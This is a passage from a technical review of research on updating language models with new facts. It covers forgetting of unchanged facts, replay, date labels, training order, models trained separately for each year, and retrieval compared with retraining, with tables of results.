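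A fact counts as popular if many facts in the graph point to its answer. The United States has the highest count. In all four models tested, with 2 to 31 billion weights, popular facts flipped more often than rare ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model retrieves many facts through the same internal routes as a popular one, so a change to these routes affects all of them. As evidence, they found that in the three models they examined, updates to popular facts changed the attention paid to immediate neighbours more than updates to rare facts did, though the pattern was mixed for more distant neighbours. Another possibility is that some correct answers of "the United States" were only good guesses, which updating easily changes.

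Similar spelling explains little of the damage. Pairs with nearly identical names flipped 64% of the time, compared with 35–39% for other pairs, but they made up less than 1% of all pairs. This is compatible with the results on invented places, because a model can represent two cities similarly even when their names are spelled very differently.

The paper takes its title from the claim that updates to popular facts spread more errors, but this claim has weaker support. Zhang and colleagues say the pattern is clearest in Qwen3.5 9B and noisier in other models. Yet in a later experiment on Qwen3.5 9B, with ten updates in each group, updates to rare facts flipped an average of 85.1% of the tested facts, compared with 80.5% for updates to popular facts.

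These rates are so high that much of the damage is probably general rather than spread through links between facts. In Qwen3.5 9B, 79.6% of facts flipped at two steps from the update and 74.6% at five. When the team made 100 updates from CounterFact, an older set of invented changes to facts, the model lost 89.9% of its correct answers to questions that shared no entity with any update. The scoring also required an exact match, so a model that merely rephrased its answers would seem to have forgotten them. The updates were also false and, unlike a real change of coach, a false update such as "Lyon is the capital of France" contradicts much of what the model has read.

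The team's remedy, PopAnchor, penalizes drift much as self-distillation does, but measures it on a small set of "anchor" questions about unrelated facts with popular answers instead of on the new training questions. The table shows flip rates with 100 anchors. MQuAKE-CF is another set of invented changes.

| Anchor facts | FACTPROP, Qwen3.5 9B | CounterFact, Qwen3.5 9B | CounterFact, Gemma 4 31B | MQuAKE-CF, Qwen3.5 9B | MQuAKE-CF, Gemma 4 31B |
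|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 89.9% | 76.5% | 89.7% | 9.3% |
| Random | 74.7% | 76.4% | 68.5% | 48.3% | 35.1% |
| Rare answers | 71.6% | 86.3% | 65.9% | 69.8% | 17.5% |
| Popular answers | 68.0% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 41.4% | 6.2% |

Popular anchors did best in every column, and even five of them reduced the flip rate on FACTPROP. But a model that still loses two thirds of the tested facts isn't fit for use. Results also seem to vary a good deal between runs, since random anchors nearly quadrupled the damage in the last column for no obvious reason.

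### Facts that are hidden rather than erased

A model that answers a question wrongly after an update may still have the fact stored in its weights. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts that training has erased from facts the model still stores but can no longer retrieve.

They first trained a small model from scratch on invented biographies, so that they knew exactly which facts it had learned. They split the possible answers to each question, such as the list of cities, into two halves. One group of 2,000 people had answers from the first half and another 2,000 had answers from the second. The researchers then finetuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half. Recall of the first group went through three phases:

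- *Collapse.* It fell to 12%, before the model had learned most of the new facts.
- *Recovery.* It rose again as training continued, although the first group's facts never reappeared in the data.
- *Erosion.* It then declined slowly and did not come back.

At the lowest point, the model still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in its own half for 86% of the old facts. But it had come to rank answers from the other half higher, regardless of the question.

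Palit and colleagues explain this by splitting the change in each old fact's internal state *h* into two parts:

*h*(*t*) − *h*(0) = *c*(*t*) + *ε*(*t*).

The shift *c* is the same for all old facts of a kind, and *ε* differs from fact to fact. Early in training, every new fact pushes the model towards the same group of answers. These pushes add up to a large *c*, which hides the old facts without changing their order. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift makes them harder to tell apart, and training partly reverses it. The individual changes *ε* keep accumulating and cause the slow erosion. When the researchers subtracted the effect of the common shift from the model's output, the collapse disappeared and only the erosion remained.

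They then looked for the same pattern in OLMo 2 1B, which had learned its facts from ordinary text. They tested it on 422 old facts from CounterFact, such as who makes a product or where a company has its headquarters, and it got 87% of them right. They finetuned it in separate runs on two kinds of new fact. The first was about 250 invented people with randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. The second was about 1,415 real products whose makers the model didn't know.

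To recover the lost facts, they edited each of 112 weight matrices. They found the single direction that accounted for the largest share of the matrix's total change since the start of finetuning, then subtracted that part of the change. It was typically only about 15% of the total, measured by squared size.

| New facts | Training step | Old facts correct | Old facts correct after the edit | New facts correct | New facts correct after the edit |
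|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Most of the facts that seemed lost were therefore still in the weights. Removing a random direction of the same size recovered nothing.

Continued training by itself also brought back some of the old facts about invented people, but never those about real products. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product's name, such as a car model, hints at its maker, so the common shift keeps helping with the new facts and training doesn't undo it. Real updates resemble the products more than the invented people, since an Italian-sounding surname or a country's language is a clue to the likely answer, so a developer shouldn't count on hidden facts returning.

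The edit is more useful for diagnosis than for repair because it also removes much of the new knowledge, but it does more than rewind the training. The edited model knew 34% of the new facts about products and recalled 88% of the old facts. At the point in training when the unedited model knew as many new facts, it recalled 73% of the old ones. The experiment used one small model, and the researchers chose new answers that did not overlap with the old ones.

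Testing a model only once, partway through an update, can therefore be misleading. A developer who was adding facts about invented people and tested the model at step 80 would have concluded that two thirds of the old knowledge was gone.

### Replay, with or without the original data

The traditional protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes older training data into an update. Developers who update someone else's model usually can't replay the original data, because few companies publish their pretraining data. Marek and colleagues found that the model itself can generate substitute data. When they gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the marker that opens a text, it produced documents like those in its pretraining data, including one about the origins of Cinderella.

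They then finetuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary finetuning lowered the scores. Penalising the KL divergence from the original model on documents that model had generated almost eliminated the drop, and so did applying the same penalty on public pretraining data from another model, OLMo 3. But plain next-word training on the OLMo 3 data caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because it makes the model learn unfamiliar text, while the penalty only trains the model to keep its predictions as they were.

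Replay also shortens training. A low learning rate reduces forgetting but needs many more training steps. With replay, the researchers could use a high learning rate without the usual forgetting.

The general-knowledge tests don't cover changing facts. For those facts, self-generated text poses a problem that Marek and colleagues did not examine. The documents an outdated model writes are outdated too, and if one names Pochettino as Tottenham's head coach, the penalty works against the update. A developer could filter out such statements or attach a date to them.

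Replaying some old facts protects the others mainly against the temporary collapse. In a simplified model, Palit and colleagues replayed 16 of 128 old facts throughout the update. This raised the lowest accuracy on the other old facts during the update from 17% to 50%, but raised their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%. Replaying a sample can stop the model from favoring new answers in general, but it does little to protect an individual fact outside the sample.

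### Replay across eleven years of the web

The experiments so far each involve one update, but keeping a model current takes many. *TiC-LM* simulates this with 114 releases of the Common Crawl web archive, from May 2013 to July 2024. A model with 3 billion weights first trains on 110 billion tokens from the earliest release. It then trains on the other 113 in order, with about 2.9 billion tokens per update.

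The researchers compared three mixtures: only the newest text, half new text and half text drawn evenly from all earlier releases, and an equal share from every release so far. In most runs, the learning rate rose to the same maximum at each update and then fell. In some, the maximum declined from one update to the next.

The scores below are log-perplexities relative to a model trained from scratch on all the releases together. A score of zero means the same perplexity as that model, and 0.082 means a perplexity about 8.5% higher.

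| Method | Total training tokens | Older releases | Newest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| New text only, declining learning rate | 440 billion | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| Half old text | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half old text, declining learning rate | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Equal shares, declining learning rate | 440 billion | −0.003 | 0.050 |
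| Retraining from scratch about every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Without replay, the model did best on the newest text and got worse on older text. Using old text for half of each update, with a declining learning rate, removed almost all of this forgetting. This method used 2.6 times less computation than periodic retraining and matched it on older releases. It did better on the newest release because a model retrained every two years is often out of date. Giving each release an equal share of the training text worked less well because, by the end, less than 1% of the text in each update was new.

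Replaying old text protected older knowledge more than using a larger model did. When the researchers trained on half as many tokens in total, increasing the model from 1 billion to 3 billion weights improved the score on older releases only from 0.079 to 0.072, where lower is better. Making old text half of the smaller model's training data brought the score to 0.028.

*TiC-LM* seems to contradict the success of self-distillation. It tried an almost identical penalty, called LwF ("learning without forgetting"). The penalty made no difference, with a score of 0.082 on older releases. This may be because LwF's frozen copy is the previous month's model, so small losses can accumulate over 113 updates. LwF also compares the two models only on new text, which may not cover what the model is forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, made one update and tested facts of the same kinds as those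 in training.

### Where forgetting does no harm

Older web text isn't equally valuable for every subject. *TiC-LM* also tested the models on accepted answers from question-and-answer sites, on the documentation of two programming libraries, and on Wikipedia. These are the scores on material from earlier periods, with the same maximum learning rate at every update:

| Test material | New text only | Half old text | Equal shares | Periodic retraining |
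|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow (programming) | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| PyTorch, a library from 2016 | −0.020 | 0.020 | 0.106 | 0.035 |
| NumPy, a library from 1995 | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.008 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.048 | 0.000 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| Wikipedia, changed passages | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia, unchanged passages | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

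Replaying older web crawls during training improved results on mathematics and NumPy, which those crawls cover well. It worsened results on Stack Overflow and PyTorch, even for answers and documentation from earlier years. Web pages from before 2016 contain nothing about PyTorch, so replaying them leaves less training for pages that cover it.

On Wikipedia, replay made little difference. Training on new text only, with a declining learning rate, improved the score on unchanged passages to 0.010, which was better than replay alone. The models often predicted a month's Wikipedia passages best after training on crawls from years later. New web pages keep repeating facts that are still true, so an ordinary update trains the model on many unchanged facts again even without replay. A narrow update, such as a set of articles about new appointments, does not repeat many unchanged facts.

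### What protects unchanged facts, and what protects replaced ones

Several ways of protecting unchanged facts have direct support. Self-distillation preserved most of them through one update with thousands of new facts, and anchors with popular answers reduced the damage from false updates. *TiC-LM* supports using a declining learning rate over many updates, though its evidence is only perplexity. The evidence for general replay pairs is weaker, because the old answers that Zheng and colleagues tested still lost probability under SYNAPSE. Training only the attention weights also protects unchanged facts, but it doesn't add new ones.

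None of these studies includes questions about who held a post in an earlier year, so none tests replaced facts properly. The changed Wikipedia passages in *TiC-LM* come closest, but they mix replaced facts with ones that are still true, and the score doesn't separate the two. Historical-max F1 after target-year finetuning is no better evidence, because the questions are undated.

Methods that train explicitly on replaced facts, such as PRISM Edit, get the best results on those facts. However, PRISM Edit taught the model most of the old answers rather than preserving answers it already knew.

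The protections for unchanged facts can't simply be carried over. A penalty on changes in output preserves the model's old answer to every question it covers, which is useful for "Who was Tottenham's head coach in 2018?" but prevents the model from updating its answer to "Who is Tottenham's head coach?" A sensible penalty would therefore cover dated questions about former coaches and undated questions about clubs that kept theirs. None of these studies tried such a set of questions. It would have to be broad, because a model can lose past-year answers that are left out of replay, as an experiment in the next section shows.

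## Can date labels or training order let one model keep both old and new answers?

Date labels and training order both help. Putting a date in front of each training text lets a model learn about a new coach while forgetting less about the old one. Training on texts in the order they appeared makes the newest answer the default, but the model loses some of its older knowledge. Combining the two has given the best results so far, though only for facts repeated many times in the training text. Developers can also train a separate model for each date, which keeps old and new answers apart but costs more and has so far produced weaker models.

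### Putting the year in front of the text

*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* is an early description of the trade-off. Researchers at Google continued training T5, a model that fills gaps in text, on news articles from 2010 to 2018. A copy trained on a single year was less accurate on the years before and after it, and accuracy fell faster for later years than for earlier ones. A copy trained on all the years together suffered from what the paper calls averaging. Some articles say the basketball player LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and others say the Lakers, so the model can end up with low confidence in both. It also tended to give the name that was most prominent over the whole period. For example, it named Zinedine Zidane instead of Carlo Ancelotti as Real Madrid's head coach in 2015.

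The researchers' remedy was to tell the model when each article appeared. An ordinary model of this kind learns P(*y* | *x*), the probability of the missing words *y* given the surrounding text *x*. They trained theirs to maximise

log P(*y* | *x*, *t*),

where *t* is the year of publication. In practice, they wrote the year at the start of the input, for example "year: 2014", and changed nothing else in the model. The missing words were names and dates, and every year supplied the same number of articles. With the year in view, "Ancelotti" and "Zidane" no longer compete to fill the same gap.

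The table gives F1 on TempLAMA, the set of dated fill-in-the-blank statements described earlier:

| Training | Total weights | 2010–2018 | 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years, no date | 737 million | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine models, one for each year | 6.6 billion | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| All years, with dates | 737 million | 29.6 | 22.2 |

Adding dates raised the score on the training years by 1.5 points, a small gain given that the model without dates seems to have had no way of telling which year a test statement was about. The gain grew with model size, from nothing at 110 million weights to about two points at 11 billion. None of the models could name people who took up a post after 2018, so the dated model scored higher for 2019–2020 because it was better at carrying forward facts that had not changed.

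Dates made more difference when the researchers updated the models with news from 2019. They drew a share *α* of the new training examples from 2019 and the rest from 2010–2018. The model without dates improved on 2019 but got worse on the earlier years. The model with dates lost very little on the earlier years as long as *α* was no more than 0.6. When half the new examples came from 2019, it took 10,000 further training steps to match a model trained on all ten years for 300,000 steps. Even with dates, training on 2019 alone caused forgetting, so the model still needed replay of news from earlier years.

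The label is also only a rough guide to when a fact was true. A news article from 2016 may describe something that happened in 2011, and fewer than 4% of the sentences in the training text mentioned a year from the period. The tests always included a year for the labelled model, so they don't show how it would answer an undated question.

### Adding and subtracting years in the weights

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time Is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, looked for the date in the weights instead of the text. They finetuned copies of a model on text from single periods and subtracted the original weights from each copy. The difference is a time vector:

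*τ*ₜ = *θ*ₜ − *θ*₀,

where *θ*₀ is the original model's weights and *θ*ₜ the weights after finetuning on period *t*. Adding the vector back to the original gives the finetuned copy. Adding fractions of several vectors gives a new model without further training:

*θ* = *θ*₀ + Σₜ *α*ₜ *τ*ₜ.

For example, averaging the 2015 and 2017 vectors should give a model suited to text from 2016. Blends like this did improve performance on the years in between.

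Time vectors are less promising for facts about who held a post. If a 2019 model names Pochettino as Tottenham's coach and a 2021 model names Conte, there is no particular reason to expect a blend of the two to answer "Mourinho" for 2020, unless the text from those two years mentions him. Nylund and colleagues tested models on news text and tasks such as summarising articles, but not on recalling dated facts. Blending the vectors for every year also did worse than training one model on all the years' text. Time vectors are therefore better for moving a model to one period than for making it hold several at once.

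### Training on the web in date order

Fabre and colleagues tested whether the order of the training text alone can keep a model current. They trained two models with 6 billion weights from scratch, each on 2.5 trillion tokens of web pages in 24 European languages. They shuffled the pages for one model. For the other, they used web crawls in chronological order, with about 315 billion tokens for each year from 2018 to 2025, and saved a finished version after each year's data.

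They built KairosQA, the source of the Tottenham record, to compare the two. It covers 7,167 series of facts, such as a club's successive head coaches. They kept only series whose answer changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025, and only the most popular fifth of subjects. About 40% of the questions ask which team an athlete played for, and about a fifth ask who won an award. Every question names a year. In the multiple-choice version, most of the wrong options are answers that were correct in nearby years, so a model has to know when a fact was true.

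The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020, and its accuracy fell almost to chance for 2024, although its training text ran to 2024. Each version of the date-ordered model did best on the year just before its text ended. The final version answered 38.6% of the four-option questions about 2024 correctly, compared with 32.4% for 2020 and 34.1% for 2018. On questions about 2023 onwards, it beat larger models from other developers, all of which got worse as the questions became more recent. The date-ordered model lagged behind the shuffled model on tests of language and common knowledge for more than half of training, then caught up.

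These scores are still low, since guessing would yield about 25%. When the final version had to write its own answers about 2024, its F1 was about 0.4 for the most popular tenth of subjects but only 0.10–0.15 for the less popular half.

The comparison is also confounded because the shuffled model was trained on text from 2020 to 2024, and the date-ordered model on text from 2018 to 2025. Fabre and colleagues argue that the extra text from 2018 and 2019 gave no advantage because it was of lower quality. The 2025 text is a bigger concern because pages written that year often mention who held a post in 2024. This probably inflates the final date-ordered version's lead on 2024, but it can't explain the whole pattern. The date-ordered version saved at the end of 2024 had not been trained on any 2025 text and still did best on 2023. The shuffled model performed like the versions saved at the end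 of 2020 and 2021, even though its training text extended three or four years later.

It is less clear whether date order changes the answers to undated questions, the kind most users ask. On TAQA, whose questions don't name a year, all the models Fabre and colleagues tested scored between 1.5 and about 10 F1 points, with marginal differences between them. They think the questions were too hard for models of this size.

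### The lost history is hard to restore

Fabre and colleagues call the weaker results on older years "relative forgetting". It was milder when the models wrote their own answers, because later versions had been trained on more text and were better at producing names. The researchers tried two ways to reduce it.

The first was to average the weights of the versions saved in different years. This is the same arithmetic as adding fractions of time vectors, although here each version grew out of the previous one. The table shows accuracy on the four-option questions:

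| Weights used | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final version only | 34.1% | 32.4% | 35.2% | 38.6% | 38.3% |
| Average, doubling the share each year | 32.3% | 31.7% | 33.8% | 33.5% | 29.6% |
| Average, equal shares | 29.7% | 26.9% | 25.2% | 24.6% | 23.7% |

Both averages did worse than the final version in every year, including the years they were meant to help with. This may be partly because the earliest versions had been trained on much less text and were weaker overall.

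The second was replay, in which half of the text for the last 30,000 training steps came from 2020 and half from 2025. This slightly improved multiple-choice results for older years, made no difference to written answers, and lowered accuracy for 2021 to 2025. Other proportions only moved the loss of accuracy from one period to another. Replay worked much better in *TiC-LM*, which mixed old text into every update, not just the last one, but it mainly measured perplexity.

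### Why a model that reads in order ignores the year

The web pages in that experiment carried no date labels, so it doesn't show whether labels would have helped the model keep its older knowledge. Zhao and Zhu varied training order and date labels separately. They invented 25,000 people and wrote 1,000 short records about each, spread over the years 2000 to 2024. Each record gave six details. A person's birthday and birth city never changed, the university and field of study changed about three times, and the employer and its city changed about ten times. They then trained small models, with 110 to 682 million weights, on the same records in either date order or shuffled order. They put the year at the start of all, half, or none of the records.

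Models trained on records in date order answered well about the period they had just been trained on and badly about the others, even when every record began with its year. Zhao and Zhu call these models specialists. Training on shuffled records with dates produced generalists, which could answer for any year.

The explanation is that a model learns to use the year only if doing so improves its predictions. In date order, two consecutive records about the same person give the same details 99% of the time, so a model can simply repeat the last employer it read about. After shuffling, only about 20% of details match from one record to the next, and the year is the only clue to which employer is right. Let *I* be the person and the kind of detail, *V* the answer and *Y* the year. Over a short stretch of training, the most that the year can reduce the model's loss is

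*H*(*V* | *I*) − *H*(*V* | *I*, *Y*),

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Zhao and Zhu put this at no more than 0.01 bits per record in date order and 0.69 bits after shuffling.

Training in date order therefore makes date labels less effective. A model learns from labels to separate old answers from new ones only when both appear within a short stretch of training. The Google researchers' labels probably helped because the researchers had shuffled the years in the training data.

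### Why specialists take fewer steps to update

Specialists have another advantage, which is that they learn replacements faster. Zhao and Zhu changed one fact at a time, for example a person's employer, and counted the training steps until the new answer became more probable than the old one. The table gives the median for facts about people the model already knew:

| Weights | With dates: ordered | With dates: shuffled | No dates: ordered | No dates: shuffled |
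|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 53 | 73 | 51 | 88 |
| 350 million | 55 | 90 | 50 | 116 |
| 682 million | 54 | 87.5 | 49 | 118 |

Training in date order reduced the number of steps by 27–58%. The reduction was similar for facts about people who were new to the model, and it remained when the researchers trained all the weights instead of a small added set.

Zhao and Zhu derive a formula for the number of steps, *N*:

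*N* ≈ *D* / (*η* · *A* · ‖*g*₀‖₁).

- *D* is the gap to close, log P(old answer) − log P(new answer), before the update.
- *η* is the learning rate. Adam, the training algorithm they used, moves each weight by about *η* in its first step, in whichever direction makes the new answer more probable.
- ‖*g*₀‖₁ measures how strongly the new answer responds to such a move. It is the sum, over all the weights being trained, of the absolute slope of the loss at the start.
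- *A* is a constant, fitted once at 1.27, which allows for later steps closing the gap faster than the first.

The first step closes the gap by about *η*‖*g*₀‖₁, so dividing the whole gap by the average progress per step predicts the number of steps needed to close it. The predicted and actual counts had a correlation of 0.91. The gap was often about the same size for specialists and generalists, but the specialists' slopes were around 2.5 times as large, mostly because of the middle layers. The specialists' advantage therefore comes mainly from closing the gap faster, rather than from starting with a smaller one.

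The formula somewhat overstates that advantage. In the smallest models with dates, the specialist's gap was 1.03 times the generalist's and its slopes were 2.02 times as large, which by the formula would halve the number of steps, but the actual saving was 27%. When Zhao and Zhu fitted *A* separately, it was higher for the shuffled models (1.42–1.67) than for the ordered ones (1.19–1.41), so using a single value makes shuffled models look slower to update than they are.

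Saving training steps also matters less for developers who update a model with generated articles, because generating the articles can take longer than training on them, as it did for SYNAPSE. For these developers, the effect on the model's older knowledge is more important.

### A shuffled past and an ordered present

Zhao and Zhu propose training one model to be a generalist for the past and a specialist for the present. They shuffled the records from before 2021 and kept their dates. They put each person's records from 2021 onwards in date order and removed the year from half of them. The shuffled records encourage the model to use the year, while the ordered ones teach it which answer to give when there is no year.

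This was the only arrangement of the records tested that gave high accuracy on both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present. The researchers repeated the experiment with invented software tools whose settings changed from version to version. When the question included the version number, the mixed model and a fully shuffled one both answered almost perfectly about old versions. When it didn't, the mixed model gave the latest setting 98% of the time, compared with 26% for the shuffled model. Both models were trained on the same records, so the difference comes from the training order.

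The mixed model also took 16–44% fewer steps to update than the fully shuffled one, and updates changed fewer of its answers about other people. Zhao and Zhu then applied four knowledge-editing methods to both models and checked whether answers about the edited person's own past changed, which few studies of editing do. ROME changed about 80% of the answers for earlier years in both models. MEMIT, AlphaEdit and ENCORE changed 14–16% in the mixed model and 19–25% in the shuffled one. Three of the four methods therefore left most earlier answers unchanged in this setting, whereas ordinary edits to Llama 3 did badly at keeping old and new answers apart. However, the invented people are an easy case because their records state each fact many times, usually with its year, which real text about a football coach rarely does.

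### Trying the mixture on Gemma 2

Developers can't easily retrain a large model from scratch, so Zhao and Zhu applied the same idea to a finished one, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. They took 5,324 facts from KairosQA and continued its training on three kinds of text:

- undated questions with the answers for 2016 to 2023, in date order (52 million tokens)
- dated questions with the answers for 2001 to 2023, shuffled (35 million tokens)
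- ordinary web text, to protect general ability (53 million tokens)

If the Tottenham series was among them, the model would have trained on the undated question with the answer "Pochettino" first, then "Mourinho" and finally "Conte". In between, it would have trained on dated questions from the whole period in random order.

Accuracy rose from 42% to 98% on undated questions about the current answer and from 40% to 99% on dated questions about past years. The model lost at most 1.1 points on three tests of general ability, and later updates took fewer steps than in the original model.

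These scores show that one model can hold both the old and new answers to thousands of questions. But the model trained on the same facts it was tested on, with roughly 16,000 tokens of questions and answers per fact, so the scores don't show that it became more current in general. Zhao and colleagues' target-year finetuning scored much lower, but its test questions came from pages the model had not trained on.

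More worryingly, the model lost about a quarter of the past-year answers it had originally got right on KairosQA facts that never appeared in the replayed history. The loss was just as large when the researchers shuffled all the new text, so date order did not cause it. Accuracy on facts from CounterFact, such as who makes a product, barely changed, going from 89.0% to 88.9%. This fits the finding that learning new facts mostly damages knowledge of similar ones. A model trained on recent coaches is therefore likely to forget some former coaches of clubs that are missing from the replay, even if its general knowledge looks intact.

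The gain in current answers depends on the training order. Zhao and Zhu ran the same procedure on one of their small models, using the records about invented people. Training in date order raised accuracy on undated questions from 25% to 93%, while training on the same records in shuffled order gave 22%.

### A separate model for each date

The simplest way to stop new answers from displacing old ones is to keep them in different models. The nine yearly models in the Google experiment did this, but they required nine times as many weights. Most of the recent work on separate models comes from finance, where the aim is to keep later knowledge out. A researcher who wants to know whether a model could have predicted share prices from the news in 2012 needs one trained on nothing written afterwards.

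*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes ChronoGPT, a series of models with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. The researchers started with 7 billion tokens of text from before 2000, added 65 billion more in date order, and saved a copy of the model after each year's text. They name computing power and the shortage of old text as obstacles. The first version had to be trained on its 7 billion tokens about three times.

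Saving copies from a single run takes little extra computation, but the later copies can lose historical knowledge, as Fabre and colleagues' model did. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) turned the series into chat models and gave them lists of American presidents to complete. No version correctly named a president elected after its cutoff, which is what the design requires. Versions from 2010 to 2014 named Barack Obama as the winner in 2008, but every version from 2015 to 2024 named George W. Bush. The older copies still have the right answer, but users have to know which copy to use.

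Training each model from scratch avoids this inheritance but takes more computing. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with 1.3 billion weights each, one for every year from 2013 to 2024. Each model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, which took about 2,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, or 24,000 hours for the set. The computing needed grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so one model on the scale of Fabre and colleagues' would need more than a hundred times as much as one of these. The years are the dates when the web pages were crawled, and crawls include older pages, so each model's training data excludes later text but includes text from earlier years. General ability hardly depended on the cutoff, with an average test score of 39.4 for the 2013 chat model and 41.8 for the 2024 one.

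These models are weaker than ordinary ones. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a larger series in date order on a trillion tokens and compared its 2024 version with other models on seven tests of common sense and comprehension:

| Model | Weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, 2024 version | 1.5 billion | 48.9% |
| Kelly and colleagues, 2024 version | 4 billion | 58.1% |
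| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 58.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | 7 billion | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 69.2% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that excluding later text reduces performance very little. That holds on some of the tests, but on average their model only matches a Gemma model with a quarter as many weights. The date restriction can hardly explain this gap, since the 2024 version was trained on text up to the end of that year. More likely, research groups can't afford as much training as Google, and training a series of models splits their budget further.

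Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, tried a compromise. They trained six small models on separate two-year slices of the web from 2013 to 2024 and combined their predictions. For a question about time *t*, the probability of the next word is

P(word) = Σₖ *w*ₖ Pₖ(word),

where the sum covers only the models whose text does not come from after *t*, and the weights *w*ₖ add up to 1. A small extra network can learn the weights. To update the system, a developer trains one more model on the newest slice and leaves the others as they are, so the older models can't forget anything.

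On a multiple-choice test of facts that change, the combination scored about three points higher than ordinary models with 3 billion weights, although each of its six parts had only 480 million. On general tests, it averaged 49.6%, compared with 52.5% for a single model of the same design trained on all the text. Each part was trained on only a slice of the text, and the system has to run up to six models for every word.

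Any such system also needs a date before it can choose its models. A question about Tottenham's coach in 2018 would go to models trained only on text written by then, which excludes everything that later articles say about Pochettino's time at the club. A question that compares the coach in 2018 with the coach today needs answers from both dates.

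## When should a model look a fact up instead of being retrained?

Looking a fact up is usually better than retraining when the answer changes often, or has changed since the model's cutoff, and the model can reach a reliable source. In the most direct comparison so far, retrieval answered more questions about recent changes than finetuning or editing did, without changing the model's weights. But retrieval also returns old documents, and the model may not use what it retrieves. Updating the weights still makes sense for slow-changing facts that come up constantly, and for models that must work offline.

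### Training, editing and retrieval on the same facts

*RAG or Learning?*, from April 2026, tests these approaches on real changes. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for answering from retrieved text.) The researchers collected 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025 in ten areas, including politics, company leadership, sport and natural disasters. One records that Larry Ellison became the world's richest person on 10 September 2025. All three models they tested had cutoffs in 2023. There are five kinds of question:

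- *History* (111 questions): Who was the richest person in the world in March 2014?
- *One date* (513): Who was the richest on 20 August 2025?
- *Several dates* (218): Who held the title at any point during 2024?
- *Several sources* (59): Which company's rising share price cost Elon Musk the title on 10 September 2025?
- *General control* (817): multiple-choice questions from an older test, TruthfulQA, which show whether an update has harmed the model in general.

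The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | History | One date | Several dates | Several sources | General control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.9 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 45.5 |
| Editing with ROME | 10.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 44.9 |
| Editing with MEMIT | 25.2 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 42.6 |
| Editing with WISE | 46.8 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 46.5 |
| Finetuning (LoRA) | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 40.3 |
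| Plain retrieval | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 16.9 | 45.4 |
| Retrieval in several steps | 6.3 | 64.5 | 47.2 | 32.2 | 48.0 |
| Time-aware retrieval (Chronos) | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 50.6 |

None of the editing methods taught the model the new facts. WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate memory, did no harm, but the model edited with it tended to give the same answer for every date. When asked who was the richest person on five dates in 2024, the model answered "Elon Musk" each time, which was correct for two of them.

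Finetuning taught the model most of the individual facts, but the model could rarely combine them, and its history score fell by about a quarter.

The comparison probably makes retrieval look better than it should. The models searched a store that held exactly the facts behind the questions, each as a short dated record, whereas a real search has to find facts in long and sometimes contradictory pages. The finetuning was also a plain LoRA run, and the paper doesn't mention using the large-scale rewriting that has worked best for adding facts.

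### Why plain retrieval seemed to lose the past

Plain retrieval and ROME both scored 10.8% on history, but for different reasons. ROME changed the model's weights and damaged the knowledge stored in them. Retrieval does not change the weights, but the prompt restricted the model to the retrieved facts, and every fact in the store dated from 2024 or 2025, so the store had no answer to a question about 2014. Under the same restriction, GPT-4o's score on history fell from 61.3% to 9.9%, although it still had all its old knowledge.

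Chronos, the paper's own method, gets around this by asking the model what it remembers:

1. The model picks out the people and things in the question and the period it asks about.
2. A search finds the records that best match both.
3. The model writes down any relevant events from that period that it knows itself.
4. The system sorts the retrieved and remembered events into one timeline. The model can add missing events or ask for another search, and the system links events that involve the same person or thing.
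5. The model answers from the timeline.

With GPT-4o, Chronos scored 64.0% on history and 96.3% on questions about one date. Without the third step, the history score fell to 6.3% and the one-date score rose slightly, to 97.7%. Chronos therefore keeps the old answers by drawing on the model's own memory, so it can't supply history the model never learned. A developer could get a similar benefit more simply by letting the model use its own knowledge when the retrieved text doesn't cover the period.

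### Weighing similarity against date

Ordinary retrieval turns the question and each record into a list of numbers and picks the records whose numbers are most similar to the question's. These numbers represent dates poorly, so Chronos adds a separate term for time. The score of a record *k* is

Score(*k*) = *α* · sim(*k*) + (1 − *α*) · exp(−Δ / *τ*).

Here sim(*k*) is the similarity, between 0 and 1, and Δ is the number of days between the record's date and the nearest end of the period in the question, or zero if the date falls within the period. The researchers set *α* to 0.75 and *τ* to 180 days, so the date can add at most 0.25 to the score. A record dated 180 days outside the period gets about 0.09 from the date term.

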